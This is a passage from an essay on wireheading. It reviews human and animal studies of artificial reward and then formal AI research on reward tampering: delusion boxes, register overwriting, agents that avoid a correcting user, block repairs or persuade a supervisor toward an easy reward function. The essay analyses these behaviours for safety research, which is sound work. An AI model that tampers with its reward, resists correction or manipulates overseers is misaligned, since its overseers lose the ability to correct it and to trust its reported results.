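The reasons non-users give may not show whether they abstain only because of the costs. A maximizer that did so might be expected to report temptation held back by fear, whereas 73 percent of Australian non-users said they simply weren't interested. But people don't always know why they avoid something, and according to the survey, they may give answers they think are socially acceptable. Even an honest answer could mislead, because a model-based agent rates a whole plan, costs included. If the overall rating is low, the agent may experience this as lack of interest, even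 if the predicted high on its own would have rated very well.

More useful evidence comes from cases where at least some of the usual drawbacks were small, or where whoever was choosing couldn't have been thinking about drawbacks years ahead. Only imagined cases remove every drawback at once.

### Soldiers and patients

In the early 1970s, American soldiers in Vietnam could easily buy cheap, very pure heroin. The sociologist Lee Robins led a study of Army enlisted men who came home in September 1971. In *Narcotic Use in Southeast Asia and Afterward* (1975), Robins, Helzer and Davis reported interviews with 898 of them. Fewer than 1 percent had been addicted to narcotics before they went to Vietnam. While there, almost half of the general sample tried narcotics and 20 percent said they had become addicted.

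After the men returned from Vietnam, their drug use fell to about what it had been before the war. Only about 5 percent of those who had been addicted there became addicted again within ten months, and about 12 percent within three years. About half of the men who had been addicted used heroin at least once after returning, but most of those who did were not addicted again.

These figures contradict the idea that heavy exposure to a strong artificial reward permanently makes a person want it above everything else. The men had come to want heroin, knew what it was like and could still find it in most American cities. But they had other reasons to stop. Heroin at home cost more, was weaker and usually had to be injected. They had also left the places, people and boredom they associated with the drug, so the cues that had gained value in Vietnam were missing. The comparison is therefore clearer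 evidence that the desire depends on circumstances than evidence of what the men valued most.

One in five soldiers became addicted to heroin in Vietnam, where it was cheap and widely available, though most had not gone there looking for it. This suggests that the rarity of heroin addiction in ordinary life has a lot to do with price and access, and that stable values don't fully explain it.

Patients with Parkinson's disease come closer to free and legal access. Their doctors prescribe drugs that restore dopamine activity: levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which act on dopamine receptors. Patients have a supply of the pills at home, and those who understand the treatment know that the pills act on dopamine.

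Some patients with Parkinson's disease begin to take far more dopamine medication than they need. In *Hedonistic Homeostatic Dysregulation in Patients with Parkinson's Disease* (2000), Giovannoni and colleagues described 15 patients who kept raising their dose despite severe involuntary movements and damage to their social lives. Doctors now call the condition dopamine dysregulation syndrome. Pezzella and colleagues (2005) found it in 3.4 percent of 202 patients at a clinic.

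The 3 or 4 percent figure does not show that so few people would want more of their own reward signal. Pills raise dopamine slowly over many minutes, unlike the brief burst that follows an unexpected reward. A high dose also has unpleasant effects that patients quickly notice. And the disease destroys dopamine cells, so these patients' reward circuits may not respond as other people's do. Evans and colleagues (2006) did find that levodopa released more dopamine in the ventral striatum of patients with the syndrome than in other patients. The size of the release correlated with how much they wanted the drug but not with how much they liked it, which fits Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking.

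More patients develop compulsions unrelated to taking pills. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behavior and binge eating, and found at least one of these in 13.6 percent. The rate was 17.1 percent among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 percent among the others. So when a drug disturbs the reward system as a whole, people seem more likely to develop an excessive desire for something in the world, such as gambling, than for the drug. This supports the view that people come to value whatever they are doing when the signal arrives, although the resulting values can still ruin their lives.

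### Rats with something else to choose

A laboratory rat doesn't worry about arrest or its long-term health, and it gets the drug for free. If price and long-term consequences were all that kept animals from choosing drugs, a rat that knew both options should choose cocaine over a sweet drink.

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir, Serre and colleagues let rats choose only one of two levers on each trial. One lever delivered an intravenous dose of cocaine, and the other gave brief access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Ninety-four percent of the rats preferred saccharin. Raising the dose of cocaine didn't reverse the preference, and even most rats that had already escalated their cocaine intake switched to saccharin when it was offered.

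The result is surprising if reward is simply the amount of dopamine that a choice produces, since cocaine raises dopamine more than a sip of sweet water does. In *Pharmacokinetics Trumps Pharmacodynamics During Cocaine Choice* (2021), Canchy and colleagues, including Serge Ahmed from the original team, proposed that timing explains it. Rats taste saccharin at once, but cocaine takes some seconds to reach the brain and act. When the experimenters delayed the sweet water, the rats' preference shifted toward cocaine. On this explanation, the rats had preferred sweet water because their brains gave the cocaine lever less credit for a delayed effect, not because they were deeply attached to natural rewards.

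An artificial agent that wireheaded would receive the reward immediately, so it would not have the delay that seems to protect rats from cocaine.

Researchers have found other limits. *Choosing Under the Influence* (Vandaele and colleagues, 2016) showed that rats already intoxicated with cocaine tend to choose more of it, apparently because the drug suppresses their appetite for the sweet alternative. The standard test leaves enough time between trials for much of this effect to wear off. Ahmed's group also found that many more rats come to prefer the drug when it is heroin and they have had long access to it. Rats may not be typical, either. In Aigner and Balster's experiment, published in *Science* in 1978, rhesus monkeys could choose between cocaine and food every 15 minutes for eight days. They chose cocaine almost every time and lost weight.

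Social contact seems to compete with drugs even better than sweetness does. In *Volitional Social Interaction Prevents Drug Addiction in Rat Models*, Venniro and colleagues (2018) trained rats to give themselves methamphetamine or heroin, then let them choose between the drug and a short time with another rat. The rats almost always chose the other rat. This held for both sexes, at different doses, and for rats that scored high on tests modeled on the symptoms of human addiction. It also held for rats that already lived with a companion, so loneliness wasn't the whole explanation.

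The preference for social contact weakened when the experimenters delayed the contact or added a shock to it. Venniro, Panlilio and colleagues (2021) found the same with cocaine when they increased the delay or effort that social contact required. Like the saccharin result, this suggests that the rats weighed each reward against what it took to get it, and would give up a drug for company when the company was prompt and easy to get.

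An older, more famous finding of this kind is less certain. In the late 1970s, Bruce Alexander and colleagues reported that rats living together in a large, interesting enclosure, later known as Rat Park, drank less morphine solution than rats in small cages. Petrie (1996) failed to repeat the effect, possibly because the rats came from a different genetic strain. The newer choice experiments don't depend on Rat Park, since each rat in them chose directly between the two rewards.

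All of these rats had experienced both options before choosing, unlike human non-users, so they are better evidence that experience with an artificial reward need not create an overriding desire for it. But a rat has no concept of its own reward signal. It learned that one lever led to a companion and the other to an injection, and the experiments could not show what it would have done if it had known that both worked through the same circuit.

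### The experience machine

Philosophers can consider artificial reward without its drawbacks. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience they wanted. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, they wouldn't know it wasn't real. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose their experiences for the next two.

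Nozick thought people would refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gave three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank isn't any particular sort. They also want contact with a reality deeper than one people have made. He was arguing against the theory that only experiences matter to how well a life goes. The example also bears on wireheading, because a being that cared only about the quality of its experiences should plug in at once.

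Most people surveyed say they would refuse to connect to Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, put a version of Nozick's question to students in New Zealand, and 84 percent said they would not connect. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 77 percent said no and 13 percent said yes.

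A refusal might have little to do with reality, though. Entering the machine means giving up one's present life for something unfamiliar, and people tend to prefer what they already have. This is *status quo bias*. De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, tested for it by turning the question around. He told American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along because of a mistake, and asked whether they would stay or go back to their real lives. The three versions of the story differed in what they said about those lives, and 24 students answered each one:

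| What the story said about the real life | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They were prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They were multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

About half chose to stay in the machine even when they would be rich outside it. If contact with reality mattered to people above all, they should have left in every version, so much of the resistance to Nozick's machine probably comes from attachment to the life one has. With only 24 answers per version, the difference between 46 and 50 percent amounts to one student.

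People can choose to stay in the machine for reasons other than pleasure, however. A student who learned that their whole life had been a simulation might stay because the people they think of as their parents and friends are inside. The student would be loyal to what came before reward in their experience, even if it turned out to be simulated. De Brigard's results weaken the claim that people value reality for its own sake, but they don't show that people value their own reward signal.

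Weijers tried to remove the bias toward the familiar by asking students about a stranger. The stranger had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither was more familiar to him, and the machine had given him most of his enjoyable experiences. The students split almost evenly on whether he should spend the rest of his life in the machine or in reality. Weijers concluded that a relatively unbiased version of the thought experiment gives no strong evidence for or against the theory that only experiences matter.

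The other confound is that people don't fully accept the scenario. Nozick's machine never breaks down, but people imagine power cuts, bedsores and corrupt operators, and some of the students who refused gave reasons that Nozick's description rules out. Their answers then reflect the drawbacks of a machine they find believable, and the same problem affects the evidence from drugs.

*Nozick's Experience Machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compared the machine with options that are easier to imagine. Twenty-nine percent of participants would enter the machine, 53 percent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89 percent would take a pill that improved their general functioning. The last figure suggests that people don't object to changing their brains as such. They are somewhat more willing to accept artificial pleasure when it comes in a familiar form and disrupts less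 of their lives, and much more willing to accept a change that helps them do things.

These surveys have an advantage over the drug figures in showing whether knowledge creates a desire for the signal, because respondents are supposed to ignore money, illness and the law. Most still refuse the original offer, but a sizable minority accept it, and a slim majority accept when the offer is a pill. Apparently, some people can come to want an artificial reward just from a description of it.

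People who would accept Nozick's experience machine may be attracted by the experiences it offers, such as writing a novel or making a friend, rather than by the reward signal that comes with them. An electrode that produced only pleasure would be closer to wireheading, and might well attract fewer people.

None of the respondents had spent time in a machine, so they were judging an imagined plan with values learned from ordinary life. Nozick's original story contains a better test. After two years in the tank, the person comes out and decides whether to go back, using a value function that the machine has been training all that time. Heath's patient B-19 and the soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam are reasons to doubt that this decision would always match the one made before entering.

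## 2008 to 2021: which formally defined agents take over their own reward

An early argument suggested that self-improving machines would leave their own reward alone. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any such system would protect its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, from modification, and would protect the equipment that measures its success from corruption. A system that wants to win at chess will win fewer games if its future self wants something else or misreads the score. Omohundro did not give a formal model, and he allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions.

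The argument assumes that the system wants something other than a high reading on the measuring equipment. Suppose a warehouse robot has a reward function that counts the parcels that land in the right bins during each step, and a register that stores the result. For its next ten steps, the robot can sort one parcel per step, which makes the register read 1 each time, or it can overwrite the register to read 100 at every step and sort nothing.

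| How the robot scores a plan | Sort parcels | Overwrite the register | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts the register's readings and adds them up | 10 | 1,000 | Overwrite |
| It predicts what will happen to the parcels and applies its current reward function | 10 | 0 | Sort |

This section calls these the register robot and the parcel robot. They can have the same world-model and self-model. Both know how the register works, how to overwrite it and what it would read afterward. They differ only in the quantity they use to rank plans, and that is enough to make the register robot tamper with the register while the parcel robot does its work.

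### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyzes agents in the register robot's position. These agents are variants of AIXI, an idealized agent defined by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what an agent would do with unlimited computing power.

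Ring and Orseau put a *delusion box* between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace any incoming observation with one it chooses. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, so the agent can set the box to send a reward of 1 every time.

Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P)·1, where the last term generously assumes perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

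P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects 0.9 from honest behavior will use the box by the time it is 91 percent sure the box exists. If we rescale the register robot's rewards so that 100 becomes 1, honest work yields 0.01 and the threshold is just over 50 percent. That threshold is a cautious upper limit. A robot that knows sorting will yield 10 in total, and that a failed attempt at overwriting will yield nothing, should try overwriting as soon as the chance of success exceeds 1 percent. Ring and Orseau assumed the agent had already explored enough to be confident enough about the box.

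Agents that don't maximize reward can also choose to fake their observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent scores a point when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and it prefers to score sooner. If reaching the goal would take ten steps and using a box that fakes the observations would take three, the agent goes for the box as long as it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 percent. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, programs the box to produce monotonous observations.

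The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It can't learn anything about the environment behind the box from signals it writes itself, so it has no lasting use for them. Ring and Orseau argued this for a version that already knows the true environment, and expected the learning version to behave similarly. They called their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because most are not full proofs.

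They also compared the reinforcement-learning agent to a human drug user, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason. It needs to fake only the reward and can leave its other observations intact, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to stop observing the real environment to achieve their objectives.

An agent that has taken over its reward can therefore still plan, and it has a reason to protect that control. Ring and Orseau considered a case in which the environment can replace the agent's program with a simpleton that sets the box's output to 0. In that case, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The register robot has a similar motive. If staff repaired the register after three steps and returned the robot to sorting, its total would be 307 instead of 1,000. Stopping the repair is worth 693 to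 the robot, compared with 10 for all the sorting it could do.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis on a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes a reinforcement learner that wireheads, and describes this as "almost by definition" the most rational choice for an agent that wants to maximize reward. That is right, but Ring and Orseau assumed such an agent by writing the reward into its utility function. They did not show that training a system with rewards produces an agent with that utility function. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne later tried to show this for capable planners.

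### Judging the future by present standards

Also in 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed the *observation-utility maximizer*, an agent that computes its own score from its history instead of receiving one from outside. If the reward function is a physical box that issues rewards, an agent that wants a high output from the box has a reason to break into it. An observation-utility maximizer, such as the parcel robot, instead runs the predicted results of each plan through the box as it now stands. That includes the plan to break in, which gets nothing if the present box rewards only sorted parcels.

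But Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also computes its own score, and it still uses the delusion box. It applies a fixed standard to its observations, and it can fake the observations. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, therefore proposed applying the standard to the agent's model of the world. The agent first infers the most probable model, q, from its history of actions and observations, h. It then scores the history by

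u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where z is a possible history of the model's internal states, including things the agent can't see, and the sum runs over all of them. In other words, the agent asks how likely each hidden state of affairs is and how good it would be.

Hibbard got the idea from thinking about his own motives. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight and silent, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He was judging his model of the dogs, since he couldn't observe them at the time. If he watched a film, it would change what he saw, but he would use it to update his model of a make-believe world, not his beliefs about the dogs.

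He also worked through a toy world with three on-off variables. The agent sees two of them and scores a point when it correctly guesses the third. It can replace what it sees with anything. The variables follow a regular pattern, which has a 1 percent chance of breaking at each step. An agent that replaces its observations can't see these breaks, and after 69 steps there is about a 50 percent chance that it has missed at least one. The agent's model predicts that replacing its observations would make its guesses worse, so it doesn't replace them.

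Here the agent avoids delusion because it needs information. Hibbard points out that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe the world, and its utility function would put no extra value on real observations. He demonstrates his approach with examples, without a theorem covering a broad class of agents. The designer also has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model. A utility function such as "1 when John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent's eventual model contains something identifiable as John Smith and his health.

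In a short note two years later, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) used the same idea to explain why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. His world-model predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, and he judges that future by his current values. This is a clear case of deliberate incomplete exploration, but it is weak evidence about which kind of agent Hibbard is, because a far-sighted reward maximizer would usually refuse methamphetamine too.

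### Treating reward as evidence

The parcel robot needs a reward function it can apply to imagined futures, and someone has to write it. This loses one of the main attractions of reinforcement learning, that people can reward a system when they like the result without defining what they like. A natural compromise is to let the agent learn its utility function.

Learning reintroduces the problem. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. The right utility function depends on where the customer is, but if the drone judges every plan by its present utility function, it has no reason to find out. So it has to judge each future by the utility function it would hold in that future, and it may then prefer futures in which it has learned a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

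Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get the benefits of learning without this incentive. Their agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function, much as de Font-Reaulx proposes for natural agents. It scores an action a by

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

summed over states s, rewards r and candidate utility functions u. B contains the agent's predictions about the world and about the reward it will observe. C is its belief about which utility function is the true one.

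By itself, this formula reduces to ordinary reward maximization. Once the agent has observed reward r in state s, it keeps only the utility functions that assign r to s, so its expected utility for s is exactly r. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the consequence with a chess player that deliberately loses and rigs its sensor to report a win, because it can then conclude that losing was the goal.

The warehouse robot can do the same. Suppose it is 99.9 percent sure that idleness is worth nothing and gives a 0.1 percent chance to an odd hypothesis that idleness is worth 100 per step. If it overwrites the register and sits idle, the register will read 100, which fits only the odd hypothesis. The robot foresees that this reading will convince it of that hypothesis, so it scores the plan at 1,000.

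Everitt and Hutter's solution is to allow only actions for which B(r | s) = C(r | s), for every reward and every state the action might lead to. That is, the reward the agent expects to see has to match what its beliefs about value would lead it to expect. After overwriting, the robot is certain of seeing 100, while its beliefs about value give that reward a probability of 0.1 percent, so the constraint rules the plan out. The score of any permitted action simplifies to

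V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The observed reward no longer appears in the calculation. Sorting is worth 10 and idling without tampering is worth 1, so the robot sorts. The designer doesn't have to list which actions count as tampering, and the agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change how likely you think it is to contain milk, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

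The robot's good behavior depends on its initial beliefs. If it gave the odd hypothesis more than a 1 percent chance, idling without touching the register would be worth more than 10, so it would stop working.

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four settings of the reward sensor. A standard reinforcement learner always went to a state in which the sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor. Their theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and they left longer sequences as an open question.

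In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter also identify a deeper problem, which is that one candidate utility function assigns value to the observed reward itself. Every reward the agent sees is consistent with this hypothesis, whether or not the agent has tampered with the reward signal, so experience can't rule it out. An agent that gives the hypothesis enough weight will want to wirehead even with the constraint in place. They suggest that a low enough initial probability might avoid this problem.

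Even without that hypothesis, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) shows that an agent that can influence which reward function it learns can sacrifice reward by the standards of every function it might learn. For example, suppose the robot's supervisor is equally likely to tell it to care about speed or neatness. A normal day's work scores 10 for speed and 2 for neatness, so the robot expects 6. If it spends part of the day persuading the supervisor to choose speed, its work scores only 9 for speed and 1 for neatness. The day is worse by both standards, but the robot prefers it because it now expects 9 instead of 6.

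### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) put many of these proposals into one framework. It used *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect the agent's actions to the things they can affect and, eventually, to the quantity the agent maximizes. An agent can have an incentive to change something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to the reward. Even when such a path exists, the agent may not have that incentive.

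In the register robot's diagram, one kind of path runs from the robot's actions through the parcels to the reward, and the other runs through the reward function. Everitt and colleagues would remove the second kind by having the agent at time k evaluate all future states with the reward function it has at time k. If Θ stands for the settings of the reward function, the agent maximizes Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ). They call this *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function, and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent might wish that its present function were easier to satisfy, but no action can change what that function is at time k.

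*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, the accompanying post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a test in a small grid world containing diamonds and a larger number of rocks. The agent's task was to collect diamonds, but it could change what earned reward by pushing a word on the grid. A standard learner soon pushed the word and collected rocks. The current-RF agent left the word alone, earning less reward but collecting more diamonds. It learned separate estimates for rocks and diamonds and followed whichever one the current rules rewarded, so its designers had to know in advance which quantities might matter.

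Current-RF optimization does not settle how an agent treats future changes to its reward function. Suppose the parcel robot could overwrite the register and then carry on sorting. If it expects its future self to follow the overwritten function, which gives 100 whatever happens, it expects the sorting to stop and so has a reason to protect its present function. If it plans as though its later actions would follow the present function regardless, it is indifferent to overwriting, except for any time that would waste.

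Everitt and colleagues compared the two versions in another grid world. The agent starts with a reward function that mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. A human user will correct the function if the agent passes by, but the agent can also change its settings.

| Agent | What it does about its reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | Changes it to reward both objects | Rocks and diamonds |
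| Current-RF agent that plans for future changes | Avoids the user and keeps the faulty function | Rocks |
| Current-RF agent that ignores future changes | Neither avoids the user nor changes the settings itself | Diamonds |

The agent that plans for future changes to its reward function behaves as Omohundro predicted. It doesn't want to wirehead, but it resists correction, so removing the desire for the reward signal isn't enough to make an agent accept correction. The agent that ignores future changes accepts correction, but for the same reason it won't protect its reward function from accidents.

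Another option is to make the agent want to learn the user's intended function, but prevent its actions from influencing which function it expects to infer. In the grid world, this agent goes straight to the user, provided it trusts the correction. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might also interrogate people forcefully to learn faster, or ignore a real correction because its assumptions about how people give feedback are wrong.

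None of this stops an agent from feeding false inputs to its current reward function. Suppose the parcel robot's function works from camera images, and the robot can show the camera a video of 100 parcels landing in the right bins at every step. If it applies its current function to the images it predicts, the video scores 1,000 and sorting scores 10. Everitt and colleagues call this *RF-input tampering*. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. An agent has some reason to keep the camera's view accurate if it relies on the same camera for its own information, but that reason disappears if it has a separate camera.

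Their main remedy, taken from Hibbard, is to feed the reward function the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. The robot believes that the parcels in the video aren't real, so the plan scores 0. But the reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly. One model might represent 90 percent confidence that a parcel is in the right bin as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training switches the agent from one representation to the other and the reward function stays the same, the agent will start to pursue the opposite goal.

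Everitt and colleagues conclude that a combination of these designs removes the incentive for both kinds of tampering, under certain assumptions. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. They also leave open how to specify a good reward function. If the robot's current function counts scans instead of parcels, the robot can score highly under it by scanning one parcel a hundred times. If the function rewards giving people what they want, the agent might prefer to change people so that they want something easy to provide.

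Current-RF optimization also needs a reward function that the agent can apply to situations that haven't happened. A programmer can provide one for parcels on a grid. But a brain circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue can't score a written description of next year's holiday, so a brain-like agent would mostly have to rank such plans with its learned value function. That function is neither the reward function nor a forecast of the register.

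## 2021 to 2022: the case that learned values attach to things in the world

Ring, Orseau, Hibbard and Everitt all studied agents whose designer had written down their scoring rule, but a brain-like agent has to learn most of its scoring rule. Based on his account of how it would do this, Byrnes expects the agent to value mainly things in the world, with a lesser desire for the reward signal.

The 2021 essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a learner that builds a world-model from experience and a value function from the rewards it has received. It can't use its reward function to check how much reward an imagined situation would bring. It has to experience the situation to find out, like someone who expects to be bored by a film the second time but enjoys it more.

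### Desires and the process that edits them

Byrnes splits this learner into two parts. One is an agent that starts with no desires and makes plans to satisfy the ones it acquires. The other is a simple process, which he calls a demon, that edits those desires whenever they don't match the reward signal. If the agent rated an outcome at 10 and the reward signal is −5, the process lowers the rating. The process doesn't understand the world or what the desires are about, so it follows a rule of thumb, known as credit assignment, and changes the value of whatever the agent is thinking about at the time.

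The system as a whole tends to get more reward as it learns, so it is fair to call it a reward maximizer. But the part that makes the plans pursues only its current desires. Byrnes thinks even experts sometimes blur this distinction when they describe reinforcement learners as planning to maximize future reward.

Reward is still necessary in this account. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model. MuZero would act at random forever if its reward function always returned 0.

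Desires attach to concepts in the world-model. A person can like football because they have a concept of football. They might enjoy a pattern of sounds they have never heard or imagined, but they can't yet want it or plan to hear it. An option's appeal also depends on how it is described. Someone who is keen on "I'm going to the gym to get ripped" may find little appeal in "I'm going to the gym", although both describe the same trip.

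An agent will want its own reward signal only if it has formed a concept of the signal and credit assignment has then attached value to that concept. The neuroscientist who is indifferent to cocaine has formed the concept but does not value it.

Byrnes also doubts that the brain separates means from ends. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. Eventually he reached for it without knowing why, because credit assignment had made the reaching attractive in itself. An agent could come to want its reward signal in a similar way if it often thought about the signal just before something good happened.

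### The register again

Like the register robot and the parcel robot, a brain-like robot knows that overwriting the register would make it read 100, but it scores plans with its learned value function. Suppose it has learned a value for each activity, adds up these values over ten steps, and has a learning rate of 0.2. If it once accidentally overwrote the register for one step, the value of overwriting rose from 0 to 0.2 × 100 = 20.

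| What the robot has experienced | Sort for ten steps | Overwrite for ten steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting only | 10 | 0 | Sort |
| Sorting, and one accidental overwrite | 10 | 200 | Overwrite |

The two robots in the table can make identical predictions about the register, but they choose differently because their histories differ by one step. The 0 in the first row is an assumption. A value function estimates the value of an untried plan from its resemblance to familiar ones, so a robot that had only ever sorted might still start with a value above 0 for overwriting.

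Byrnes makes the same point about himself in his 2022 series on brain-like AI. He has never taken cocaine, and although he is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, he feels almost nothing when he imagines taking it. In his view, credit assignment responds strongly to taking a drug and hardly at all to hearsay or to papers about how the drug binds to its targets. An agent's predictions can therefore contradict its value function indefinitely while the value function still determines what the agent does.

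This makes the brain-like agent similar to Dewey's observation-utility maximizer, which judges a plan to break into its reward box by the box's present standards. But credit assignment keeps changing the brain-like agent's standards, generally toward the reward function, and the agent may object to some of those changes. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream drifted from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. He expects an agent that understands credit assignment to sabotage it by default, unless it has come to approve of it. So the agent could resist correction without wanting any reward, as one of Everitt's agents did when it avoided the user.

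### Why the signal might get little credit

Byrnes's first reason is that a reward signal comes after whatever caused it. If credit goes mainly to the thoughts that came slightly before the surprise, it goes to the candy rather than the signal the candy set off. The temporal-difference rule assigns credit this way, since it updates the value of the situation the learner has just left.

The brain's timing complicates this case. Suppose someone is thinking about last night's television show when a stranger punches them in the back. If credit went to whatever they were thinking at that moment, they would become afraid of the show. Byrnes believes the brain mostly avoids this by turning attention to the pain before assigning credit. But if credit assignment waits long enough for a person to notice a pain, it may also wait long enough for them to notice that they feel wonderful. Credit sometimes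 goes to much earlier experiences. Nausea, for example, puts people off foods they tasted a few hours before, apparently because the neurons that represent a taste stay in a special state for hours after firing.

His second reason is that the first concept to predict a reward well tends to keep the credit, which he calls "Finders Keepers". A child learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward. Years later, they learn that certain neural signals predict it equally well. By then there is no surprise left to explain, so the new concept gains nothing. Psychologists call this *blocking*, and a simple rule reproduces it. Each time a reward arrives, every active concept changes by

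change = 0.2 × (reward − summed prediction)

where the summed prediction adds up the values of all the active concepts. Let candy give a reward of 1. The value of "candy" rises from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, and eventually reaches 1. If the concept "signal in my brain" now becomes active as well, the summed prediction is 1 + 0 and the change is 0.2 × (1 − 1) = 0. The new concept stays at 0 however much candy the person eats.

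This protection fails for a drug because nothing the person already values predicts the drug's effect. Suppose the drug delivers a reward of 5 while the concepts "this drug" and "signal in my brain" are active, and neither concept has any value yet.

| Dose | Reward minus summed prediction | Value of each concept afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.96 |
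| 4 | 1.08 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 2.31 |

The two concepts share the credit for a reward of 5, so the value of each approaches 2.5. After the first dose, the signal is already worth as much as candy. Steinberg's rats are a real example of blocking failing, because activating their dopamine neurons created a surprise that would otherwise have been absent.

This result depends heavily on the order of learning. If the concepts "candy" and "signal in my brain" had both been active from the first piece of candy, each would have ended up at 0.5. Human children eat candy long before they learn neuroscience, but an artificial agent might not learn things in that order.

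Third, credit assignment may have built-in biases that favor simple sensory concepts over abstract ones. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea, but they don't easily learn to link tastes with shocks or sounds with nausea. Byrnes suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea may receive information about tastes but not sounds. A similar restriction could give "sweet taste" an advantage over "activity in my dopamine neurons". He says he is still confused about how this works.

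A bias of this kind would do less to stop a person from valuing the feeling of pleasure, because that feeling is hardly abstract. Byrnes counts "feeling good" as a reward concept in a broad sense, but notes that the feeling and the signal are different. An artificial agent might not have the protection at all, since its reward could be a simple sensory input. In a comment on Turner's 2022 post about reward, the computer scientist Wei Dai imagined an agent that receives its reward as one of its inputs, becomes curious about the number, and eventually considers trying to raise it.

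### A weak drive but not a strong one

All three reasons reduce the credit that goes to the signal, but none reliably brings it to zero. Sometimes a person is thinking about how good something will feel when the reward arrives, and that thought gets a share of the credit. Byrnes therefore expects a brain-like agent to develop a weak wireheading drive by default, and he thinks it would be hard to prevent entirely. Engineers might have to find the concept of reward inside the agent's world-model and disconnect it from the value function by hand, and nobody yet knows how to do that in such a system.

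He doesn't expect a strong drive, because credit also goes to food, friendship and everything else that comes before reward. In the 2021 essay, an agent with a strong drive cares about nothing except reward, so a single lasting desire for anything else is enough to rule out a strong drive by definition.

That is true, but it rules out very little. Suppose credit assignment gives a share w of the value of the warehouse robot's work to the concept of the number in the register, and the rest to the concept of sorted parcels. Each step is worth (1 − w) × parcels sorted + w × register reading. Ten steps of sorting are worth 10 whatever w is, because at each step the robot sorts one parcel and the register reads 1. Ten steps of overwriting are worth 1,000w, which exceeds 10 when w is above 1 percent. A robot that gave 98 percent of the credit to parcels would have only a weak drive by Byrnes's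 definition, but it would still stop sorting and overwrite the register.

The result depends on how the value function handles numbers it has never seen. If the robot had learned only that a register showing some reward is good, a reading of 100 would be worth no more than a reading of 1, and overwriting would score 10w, which is always less than sorting. Many of Pascoli's mice switched to the laser once it became stronger, which is a reason not to rely on this kind of ceiling. But those mice had felt the stronger stimulation, and the robot is only imagining a higher reading.

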